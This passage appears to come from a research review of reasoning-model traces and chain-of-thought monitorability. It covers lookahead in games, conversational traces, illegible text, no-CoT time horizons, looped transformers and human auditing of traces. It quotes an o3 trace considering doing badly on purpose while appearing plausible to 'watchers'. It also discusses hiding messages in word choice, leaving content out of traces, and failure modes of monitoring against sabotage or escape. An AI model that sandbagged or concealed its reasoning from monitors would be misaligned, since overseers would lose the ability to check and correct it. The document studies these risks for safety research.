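The models' search trees were shallow. Each model's maximum depth averaged between 1.00 and 3.48 moves, with a mean of 1.78 across models. At a depth of 1, a model considers its own move but no reply. An earlier study estimated that people search four to six moves deep, with more skilled players searching deeper. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the study could not observe people's search trees directly and inferred their depth from the moves they made.

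Models that searched more won more games, but breadth, the number of first moves a model considers, seemed to matter more than depth. After Chen and colleagues controlled for breadth, depth did not help predict the win rate. With only 14 models, though, they could easily have missed a modest effect of depth.

#### Which parts of the tree affect the move

To find out how the models used their trees, the researchers fitted four simple programs to predict each chosen move. All four score a board in the same way, adding points for pieces near the center and for unblocked patterns, such as two or three in a row, and subtracting points for the opponent's. They differ in how they use the tree.

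Suppose a model considers two moves, A and B. The board scores 5 after A, but the opponent's reply lowers it to −3. The board scores 2 after B, and the reply lowers it to 1.

- The full-tree program works back from the end of each line and assumes that each side plays its best move. It values A at −3 and B at 1, so it favors B.
- The myopic program scores the board right after the model's own move and ignores everything deeper. It values A at 5 and B at 2, so it favors A.
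- The discount program mixes the two. It values a move at (1 − γ)h + γV, where h is the score right after the move, V is the value after the opponent's best reply, and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, A is worth 1 and B is worth 1.5. If γ is 0.1, A is worth 4.2 and B only 1.9.
- The no-tree program ignores the trace and scores every legal move.

The programs make each move's probability proportional to e raised to the move's value, so the myopic program would give A a probability of about 95%.

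The myopic program predicted the moves better than the full-tree program for all 13 models that had enough data. When only one program was right, the myopic program was right 1,236 times and the full-tree program 512 times. The best value of γ was close to zero for every model. In the earlier study of people, the program that searched the tree predicted better.

The researchers repeated the analysis with a more general scoring rule to check whether their original rule had biased the result. The myopic program still fitted better for every model, but γ was no longer zero for three of them. It was 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. Some of the models may therefore have used the deeper positions to some extent.

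The team also deleted chosen paragraphs from the traces of three models, gave each model what was left, and made it pick a move almost immediately. Deleting the paragraphs that announced the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting the whole discussion of the chosen move changed it in 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns in the three models. When the team put back only the paragraphs that mentioned the model's own next move, the figure dropped to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the paragraphs about the opponent's replies made almost no further difference.

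This test has a weakness. A paragraph that mentions only the model's own move can still contain a verdict on it, such as "this looks strong", and the model may have reached that verdict by looking ahead. Restoring the paragraph would then also restore the result of the deeper search. The fitted programs do not depend on the edits, so they provide some separate support for the conclusion.

#### A beginner's strategy

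These models differ from expert human players but resemble people new to a game, who also used quick, shallow simulations in research cited by Chen and colleagues. Oddly, the models write out some deep lines of play, as an expert might, but then choose much as a beginner would. The researchers suggest that a model may fail to carry information back through a long text, or may have learned to give little weight to its own predictions of distant positions, which are often wrong. They also note that people feel the effort of useless thinking, while little in a model's training discourages it.

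This is very different from the search Sutskever had in mind when he compared reasoning models to chess programs and AlphaGo. Those programs are hard to predict partly because they look far ahead and act on what they find. The language models in this tournament mostly compared a set of first moves, which a person could also do.

The result still matters for auditing because a strong player would naturally look for the reason behind a move in the longest line of analysis, which is usually the wrong place to look with these models. The list of moves the model considers is more revealing, especially for models that consider only a few, because choosing a short list settles much of the decision. The trace may not explain why those moves made the list.

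The editing test is also relevant to Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that a trace need not work as reasoning. In this game, the content of the trace clearly affected the choice. But the models played the same move in 40% to 68% of turns even after the whole discussion of it was removed from the trace, so the board and the rest of the trace were often enough to lead them to that move.

### Traces that read like a conversation

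Based on reasoning traces, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models work by simulating a discussion among people with different personalities and areas of expertise.

The researchers collected traces from DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and, for comparison, ordinary models on 8,262 problems. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four kinds of conversational behavior: asking a question and answering it, changing perspective, disagreeing, and reconciling views. Among traces of similar length, the share containing repeated questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and the gap for changes of perspective was about 21 points. These behaviors were also more common on harder problems.

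In one task, DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire". Gemini identified seven perspectives in the trace. One proposed alternatives, and another objected to changes in meaning, for example, "But that adds 'deep-seated' which wasn't in the original."

Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. It assigned 82% of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test could not show how often Gemini mistakenly finds several voices in one person's writing. A mathematician working alone may also write "wait, that can't be right" in private notes, so such a phrase is not enough to show that there is a second voice.

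#### Does the conversation help?

The researchers ran two kinds of experiment to test whether this behavior improves accuracy. In one, they changed the activations of a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. A tool called a sparse autoencoder had separated these activations into 32,768 features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. While the model solved arithmetic puzzles, they strengthened a feature that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and pushing the feature in the opposite direction lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

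This is good evidence that something linked to the feature helps, but that something may not be a debate. The model also checked its results about six more times per trace, so an "Oh!" may simply prompt it to recheck its work. The gain was also unusually large, as conversational features picked at random beat other random features by only about four percentage points.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, on the same kind of puzzle. They rewarded correct answers and the right format, but not conversation. Questions and disagreements still became more frequent as accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%. Reconciliation hardly increased, so the model mostly did not try to combine the competing approaches in a trace.

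Some models were first trained on 500 worked solutions written as dialogues, and others on solutions to the same problems written as monologues. After 40 steps of reward training, the Qwen model trained on dialogues scored 38% and the one trained on monologues scored 28%, though the two later converged. The gap was larger for Llama-3.2-3B, at 40% against 18% after 150 steps. A conversational style can evidently help a small model learn faster.

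Kim and colleagues also estimated that social behavior accounts for more than 20% of the reasoning models' advantage over ordinary models, counting cases in which conversation leads to more checking or backtracking. They calculated this from correlations in the 8,262 problems, and the figure depends on their assumptions about what causes what. Even if the estimate is right, other factors account for most of the advantage.

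People often use the strategy in these traces. The resemblance is not surprising, because much of the human writing that the models learned from is argument. It also helps readers, because an objection followed by a reply is easy to understand. But the objection may not have changed the answer, as the ignored lookahead in four-in-a-row shows.

### Stopping at the first attempt

It is fairly easy to tell when an attempt at a puzzle or board game has failed, but this is not true of much real work. The research group Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they held the models to the standard they expect of people. The leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

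In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee. In the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and reused existing ideas. An experienced researcher would be more likely to draft a plan, find its weak point and start again.

This is a difference in strategy, but junior staff in a hurry often work the same way. It also suggests that the models don't always search through a vast number of possibilities. Zhang and colleagues did find plenty of trial and error on hard exam questions. The models may search less in research because nothing clearly shows them that a first draft is poor. However, Epoch did not have the raw traces, so it could not see everything the models considered.

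### Unusual concepts and newer models

None of these experiments was designed to detect an unusual concept. Chen and colleagues scored positions by counting pieces in a line, so they would not have noticed if a model was using some other idea. Kim and colleagues asked Gemini to describe each voice with a human personality questionnaire, so the answers were bound to describe human personalities. Fedorenko's group still wants to know whether models represent information the way brains do. Researchers have found more direct evidence in chess, where they extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

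The comparisons of strategy are also limited because they mostly cover small tasks and open models from 2025. Newer models have improved quickly at some games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the difficult strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That would probably be hard for a model that relied entirely on shallow choices, although a good sense of which positions are promising can substitute for a lot of lookahead.

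Other games remain difficult. Epoch AI tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex game in which an expert human completes 20 of 21 objectives. All three scored far lower. Giving them all the strategic advice an experienced player could think of raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. So knowing a good strategy was not enough for them to play well, but we can't tell from the scores whether they planned too shallowly or had some other problem.

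The timing results have held up across several open models and different kinds of problem, so they may well extend to newer systems that still write out most of their work. The lookahead result is less secure because it comes from one game, and some exceptions already appeared under the more general scoring rule.

Token counts and search trees are also flawed measures because they depend on the model writing down what it does. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps, which is one reason its reasoning is harder to monitor. If Astra wrote a short trace for a problem that takes people a long time, the problem might have been easy for it, or it might have done the work in its activations. Similarly, a shallow tree could mean that the model barely looked ahead, or that it looked ahead without writing the moves down.

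## How much of the reasoning is written down in language people can read?

A reader may be unable to follow a model's reasoning from its trace because the text isn't ordinary language, or because the model did some of the reasoning without writing it down. Odd text is easy to spot, and researchers have collected many examples since 2025. Unwritten reasoning doesn't appear in the trace, so researchers test for it by stopping a model from writing out its reasoning and seeing which problems it can still solve. The best-known measurement of unreadable text now appears to be largely the result of a badly configured copy of the model, but the ability of models to reason without writing grew sharply in 2026.

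### Why training could change the language

Outcome-based training reinforces whatever text came before a right answer, whether or not a person could read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the older method for the final stage of chatbot training, which relied almost entirely on text that people had written or rated. The paper cites experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from legible English. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) compares this drift to the way the languages of isolated populations grow apart.

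Cost can also make reasoning less readable. Long traces are expensive, so developers have a reason to penalize length. A model penalized this way might drop small words first, then explanations, and finally everything an outside reader would need to follow the argument.

Several things keep a model's written reasoning in human language. The model starts with human language, whose words already have useful meanings. If it needs to distinguish a robust plan from a merely clever one, it can use the words "robust" and "clever", so it gains little by inventing a code.

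Developers also usually penalize a model for straying from the network it was before reward training. In a common form, the penalty for each token is

β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the network in training gives to the token, p_old is the probability that the original network gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original network would write "marinade" at some point in a physics solution one time in 100,000, and the new one would write it one time in 100. The logarithm of that ratio is about 6.9. If an ordinary word goes from 20% to 30%, the logarithm is only 0.4. New vocabulary therefore gets a large penalty, but a familiar word with a new meaning gets almost none as long as it looks plausible in context. Schulz warns that the penalty could therefore favor hidden changes of meaning over visible ones.

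Finally, a model has to write its answers in a form that people or checking programs accept. The same network writes the reasoning trace and the answer, so a private language for the trace would be an extra language to learn.

### The oddities on record

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, now nearly two years old, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning traces. For the later model R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that belonged to the intended language. The company reported that making the traces more readable in this way slightly lowered performance.

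OpenAI's o3 produced stranger text. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes an o3 trace that raises the option of doing badly on purpose and then continues, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers". The word "watchers" is slightly odd, but a reader can guess that it means people who might check the work. Another o3 passage reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats a few of these words more than ten times. GPT-5's traces contained long runs of dots, and a commenter on the post said that nearly every block had exactly 16.

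Compressed fragments are a milder problem for readers. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility is Ours* says that traces from models that have had capabilities training but not yet safety training read like personal notes. Someone who knows the task can usually fill in what such notes leave out, but nobody can do that for a word repeated ten times.

1a3orn lists six possible causes of the odd words, which can act together, and suggests how to tell them apart.

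| Possible cause | How the odd words arise | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | Words take on private meanings that make the model's thinking more compact | Removing them hurts accuracy a lot |
| Accidental habit | A stumble happens to occur in a successful attempt, and the reward reinforces it along with the good reasoning | Removing them costs little or nothing |
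| Clearing the context | Filler pushes a stuck line of thought further back in the text, which makes a fresh start easier | They come in large chunks, and removing them hurts somewhat |
| Deliberate hiding | The model tries to keep its thoughts from human readers | They are more common when the model has reason to expect a reader |
| Random drift | The language wanders because nothing holds it in place | Penalizing them costs nothing |
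| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines become active together and interfere | They appear mostly on unusual questions and do not increase much during training |

Deliberate hiding fits the evidence worst. When o3 was solving routine science puzzles, the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as frequent in its traces as in normal human text. The figure was lower, at 6,943 times, on puzzles about AI alignment, where o3 had more reason to expect scrutiny. DeepSeek's small loss of performance counts against pure random drift, because penalizing words that didn't help the reasoning should not have reduced performance.

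There is better support for the idea that gibberish is an accidental habit. In the discussion of the post, Bronson Schoen quotes a Meta paper about a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and faded early in training, but it could increase later, after some attempts containing it had succeeded. This happened especially in software engineering tasks, where attempts are long and a single reward at the end applies to the whole attempt.

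One o3 trace seems to show the model clearing the context. After repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, the model wrote, "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back", and then reasoned normally. But the model might have recovered anyway, and one trace isn't enough to tell.

1a3orn expects the true history to be messy. A word might begin as an accident, persist because it helps the model get unstuck, and only later acquire a meaning.

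### How common is illegible text?

In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, a researcher writing as Jozdien tried to measure how readable a model's reasoning is. DeepSeek-R1 answered 100 questions from GPQA-Diamond three times each, without seeing the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o scored each trace for illegibility. R1's traces averaged 4.3. The paper reported that 29.4% of them scored 7 or more, and many of these were complete gibberish.

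R1 is an open model, so any hosting company can run it. Jozdien had run it through Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code on the same questions through another company, Novita, and recalculated the original figures from Jozdien's data.

| | Original run (Targon) | Repeat (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
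| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace in the repeat scored above 5, and nostalgebraist judged none of them meaningfully illegible. Targon's copy also gave more wrong answers, so it was probably damaged in some way. Most of the gibberish therefore most likely came from the way Targon ran the model, not from anything R1 learned in training. We can't check this directly against DeepSeek's own service, because DeepSeek no longer offers R1 there.

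The gibberish does not seem to have helped. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more, its answers were wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's answers to the same questions. Jozdien accepted that the paper did not support some of its claims, but pointed out that illegible text can be worse than clear text and still be better than none. That would matter for oversight, since the model would get more from the text than a reader could. Jozdien had also run 100 questions 100 times each and found very little overall link between legibility and correctness. Many individual questions did show a link, but on some the legible traces were more often correct and on others they were less often correct.

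Jozdien later heard from others that GPT-4o sometimes gave high illegibility scores to text that was readable but difficult, as quantum mechanics is for most people. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) instead judges traces by what weaker models can do with them. This is closer to what a monitoring program needs, but a weaker model might make good use of shorthand that a person can't understand.

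The correction to the R1 figures does not explain o3's strange words, because those traces came from OpenAI's own model, not a hosting company's copy. R1 and o3 are also both old, and outsiders cannot count how often such text appears in the private traces of newer models.

### Hidden meanings and alien reasoning

Text that looks normal can also carry a second message. A commenter on 1a3orn's post gives the example of a model that could equally well call a plan "firm", "robust", "sound", "reliable", "reasonable", "accurate", "clear" or "smart". A choice among eight words can carry three bits of information, and a page contains many such choices. 1a3orn replies that researchers have found it hard to teach models to reason this way.

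Schulz defines alien reasoning as reasoning that uses concepts and rules of thumb completely foreign to human thought, with no simple translation into ordinary language. A reader might know all the words and still not follow it, like a layperson reading a proof in very abstract mathematics. By contrast, the odd text in o3's traces could be hard to read only because of its vocabulary or noise. Schulz expects alien reasoning only in very capable models, once relying on ideas that people can understand has begun to limit them. As of October 2025, Schulz knew of no model that had encoded its reasoning to a significant degree without being instructed or specially trained to do so.

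### Reward training can make traces more informative

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that traces often become more useful to a reader early in reward training, which suggests that this training does not always steadily erode the language. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. Instruction-following tasks set conditions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.

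To score the traces, the researchers mostly put hints into questions and had another model judge from the trace whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the judge catches, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A judge that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.6, while one that flipped a coin would score 0.25.

Training on all four kinds of data raised the score by 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. Training on mathematics alone raised it by 0.11 and then lowered it by 0.04. Training on science alone raised it by 0.06, with no further gain. The early gains are somewhat overstated because they compare the starting score with the best score at any point in those 300 steps. Instruction-following data helped most. When the researchers added 600 steps of it after other training, the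 larger model's best score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 without any such data.

The researchers attribute most of the improvement to less random responses and more attention to the question. They did not find that the models relied more on their own traces. A model that attends more to the question is more likely to mention a hint in it, which makes the trace more informative but not a better account of the whole computation. Scores were also lower on harder test questions, where people would most want a good trace.

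These experiments were short and used tiny models, but OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports something similar for large ones. Reward training did not materially reduce how much a monitor could learn from a model, even at the scale of the company's leading systems at the time. Longer traces were generally more useful to the monitor. A small model that wrote a lot could perform as well as a larger one that wrote little, and the small model was easier to monitor but took more compute to run.

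The evidence that models steadily drift into a private language is weak. Reward training has produced strange words and can reinforce gibberish, but the traces of most models that outsiders can inspect are still readable.

### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

Reading the text is only useful if the reasoning is in it. Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect that it is, at least for hard tasks. A model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one forward pass, and a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token.

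On sufficiently difficult tasks, a model of the usual design must use its trace as working memory, and people can by default understand what it writes there. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property. The first claim follows from the network's design. The second depends on habits the network learned from human text, which training could in principle undo.

The next step in the argument for safety is that sabotaging a project or escaping from a company's servers would probably take planning, which is difficult enough to need working memory. The plan should then appear in the trace, where a person or a program could notice it.

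Korbak and colleagues list several ways this could fail. A model's visible reasoning might look harmless while the harmful part, if it is short enough, happens in the activations. Some dangerous actions might need little reasoning. The argument also doesn't apply to easy tasks. Models often write out their intentions on those too, with phrases such as "Let's hack", but they don't have to, and they could stop if they were penalized for length or knew that someone was reading.

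This argument covers only tasks difficult enough that a model has to write something down to complete them, so it covers fewer tasks if the model can do more before writing.

### Measuring what a model can do without writing

Researchers express this ability as a time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long each would take a person, and make the model answer at once, with no trace. They then find the length of problem at which the model succeeds half the time. A curve for this purpose is

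P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. With a horizon of 40 minutes and k equal to 1, the model would solve 80% of ten-minute problems and 20% of those that take a person 160 minutes.

On December 2, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on how well AI models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. These times describe how hard the problems are, not how long the models computed. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor,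 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that oversight depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The human times are the least certain part of such estimates. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, an earlier study of the same kind by Ryan Greenblatt, used times that Claude Opus 4.5 estimated a typical AIME competitor would need for each problem, rather than measured times. By that measure, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes when it answered without a trace, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Greenblatt thought the times looked roughly reasonable but wanted real measurements to correct them. If every estimate were twice the true time, the horizons would also be twice too long, but the ratio between two models would not change. Correcting such an error could reduce AISI's figures to 20 minutes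 and three minutes, and Astra's horizon would still be nearly seven times as long.

Contamination would be a more serious problem. Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, and a model trained on one could recall the answer without working it out. When a model isn't allowed to write out its working, recall looks the same as fast mental arithmetic. Recall would inflate the result most for long problems, which a model could otherwise rarely solve without writing. Older models were also trained on text from the internet, so contamination could explain Astra's lead only if Astra's training data included more of the problems or Astra remembered them better. Either is possible because Astra is newer and larger.

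Testers also have to make sure that the model isn't writing out its reasoning. Schulz points out that blocking the trace is not enough, because a model can reason in the answer itself. Testers can also underestimate what a model can do without written reasoning, because some models do better when they can write meaningless filler, such as strings of dots, and a model might perform badly on purpose.

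#### A second estimate for Astra

A broader set of tests supports the same conclusion. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers 43 benchmarks from different fields, which models attempted without a chain of thought ("no-CoT"). GPT-5.5, one of the best models available at the time, had a time horizon of about three minutes, and frontier models' horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The paper's median forecast was that they could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

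They then ran Astra on the same tests. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from three minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years, and going to 40 almost four.

The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every problem, which left the researchers too few failures to estimate the point where it fails half the time. They therefore added imaginary benchmarks with problems that would take a person between two and 96 hours, and assumed Astra would solve none of them. The assumption is sensible, but the estimate depends partly on how many of these benchmarks they add and how long they make the problems.

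Astra's gains were clearest on tasks that need one step after another, such as following a chain of lookups, computing a hash (a scrambled code derived from a piece of text) and solving puzzles. This is some evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain the gains, because testers can generate a new lookup chain from random entries, and a model couldn't recall its answer from online text.

These figures don't suggest that Astra could do a day's work without writing, so Korbak and colleagues' argument still holds for tasks of that length. But the trace of a long task might now contain much less than it used to. If a model can do in its activations what takes a person 20 minutes, it could complete a long project in steps of that size, writing only a short result after each one. The trace would then list the model's conclusions in readable language without recording how it reached them.

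### Pretraining and recurrent depth

People have proposed two explanations for this growing ability. Models may simply be getting better at predicting text, or a change in the network's design may be letting them do more computation before producing each token.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found evidence for both. It looked at base models, which have been trained only to predict text. The usual measure of a base model's quality is perplexity, or how uncertain it is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a trace, as were models with certain design changes.

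Every developer tries to lower perplexity in this stage of training, so the ability to work without text comes with ordinary progress, even if no developer aims for it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link and asked all the leading companies to publish such evidence for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

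In OpenAI's study, by contrast, reward training combined with training on text written by other models could make a model better at controlling what it puts in its trace. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. Pachocki and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect traces to become less useful as models grow more intelligent.

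#### How repeated layers change the limit

The dispute centers on recurrent depth, which means running some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. A network that does this is also called a looped transformer. In one version that Schulz describes, the early layers run once, the middle layers run repeatedly, and the late layers turn the result into a token. On each repetition, the middle layers receive both the output of the early layers and their own previous output. A late result can therefore reach an earlier layer without passing through text. Korbak and colleagues argue that this cannot happen in the usual design, and they name looped transformers as an exception.

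Suppose a network has five early layers, ten middle layers and five late layers. Normally, a calculation can pass through 20 layers before the model has to write something. If the middle layers run four times, it can pass through 5 + 4 × 10 + 5 = 50 layers. The network has no more stored numbers, but the longest calculation it can do without writing anything is two and a half times as long.

That is still far less than writing allows. A trace of 1,000 tokens lets the original network pass through 20,000 layers in sequence, and the looped one would need about 2,000 repetitions to match that in a single pass. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of writing, because a token carries much less information from one step to the next than a full list of activations does. Even so, a handful of loops would only raise the limit on how much the network can compute in sequence without writing.

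#### How much did it contribute to Astra?

Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information* reported that the model used recurrent depth and that this could hide some or all of its reasoning. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Greenblatt as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

Pachocki responded that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race into unmonitorability. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* introduces and translates Raschka's article, whose main point is that the longest chain of computation between tokens in today's leading models, including Astra, is less than twice as long as in GPT-4, released in 2023. If so, any loops in Astra cannot have added enormous depth. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing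 its work* (2026) points out that people on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper that asked developers to track this. Greenblatt and Pachocki both co-wrote that paper.

Raschka does not think that loops explain Astra's short traces. He argues that a better model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write less. In the GPT-5.6 family, Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody has argued that this makes Sol harder to interpret. He accepts that Astra's traces have become less useful for monitoring, as OpenAI's system card states, but sees no evidence that the loops caused this.

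His explanation works well for short traces but less well for tests in which a model can't write down any reasoning, because avoiding mistakes in written work is different from sustaining a long calculation without writing anything. Better pretraining could account for part of the improvement on those tests, as OpenAI's study suggests, but Astra moved years ahead of a trend that already included steady improvements in pretraining. Its largest gains were also on step-by-step tasks, where extra depth should help most. Both facts are consistent with a contribution from recurrent depth.

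Pachocki's figure is harder to assess. Doubling the depth could more than double the time horizon, since a small increase can be enough to finish a calculation that would otherwise stop just short. OpenAI could settle most of the question by training two networks on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing what each can do without writing down its reasoning.

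## Can a reader tell from a trace how the answer was reached?

Even if a model writes out most of its reasoning in plain English, an auditor might still want to know which steps produced the answer, whether the answer is right, and whether something improper influenced it. Researchers have tested readers on each of these questions, with very different results.

### Which sentences influenced which?

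Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can see which sentences in a trace affected later ones. To find the right answers, they chose a target sentence in each trace, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model generate the target again with everything else before it unchanged. They had turned off the random choice of tokens, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence had a different meaning, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

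Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with the ratings every time.

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which had both solved the same 15 school arithmetic problems. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked, and participants had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw the start of the sentence the model wrote when the influential one was missing.

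In one question, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A, a remark that James is doing sprints
- B, a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D, a suggestion to understand the components first

The correct answer is C, though B is tempting because it contains the number. The model could still take the 60 meters from the problem when B was missing, but when C was missing, it started a sentence about what it should find first.

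Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The highest score was 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did people with a scientific background. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but that option was right on only ten of those questions, or 40% (the paper's abstract gives 42%). People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

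Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning models use language under very different rules from people, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. It measured what changes the next sentence, not what the final answer depends on. Either version of the sentence about James could lead to the right total of 540 meters. Deleting a sentence also reveals nothing when the same information appears elsewhere, as it does with B. And when a model always picks its most likely token, a tiny change in the probabilities can switch it to a sentence that was already almost as likely. Rerunning a trace many times from the same point can distinguish these accidental switches from real dependence, but a reader needs a computer and access to the model to do that.

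Some links were easy to see. In a problem about a dance class, the model wrote that it would calculate 25% of 16, which influenced its later statement that 16 divided by 4 is 4. Most participants who agreed on an answer picked that one. People seem to identify links better when one calculation leads to another than when a stock phrase changes the model's direction.

Readers also disagree about which steps in a solution matter most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions only about four steps long and asked which step led most directly to the answer. The participants' agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, depending on the solution's format, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

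### Finding a mistake in the working

The same people were much better at finding errors. Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, factual and logic problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They planted one mistake in some of the solutions, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. Participants had to name the faulty step or report that there was none.

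| Format | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct solutions | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Winning solution from a majority vote, with its share of the votes | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

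Plain text gave the best results, although slightly more people preferred a solution with a plan. Each participant judged each format only once in this part of the study, so every percentage is based on fewer than 50 judgments, and the smaller gaps may be due to chance. The formats also differed in wording and length. Still, the plain-text result is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a trace by reading it, at least when the trace is four steps long and the reader knows enough to recognize a mistake.

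Neither condition holds for hard problems. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates problems that most of them could not solve, taken from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with DeepSeek-R1's answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw different supporting text.

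| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation in favor of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

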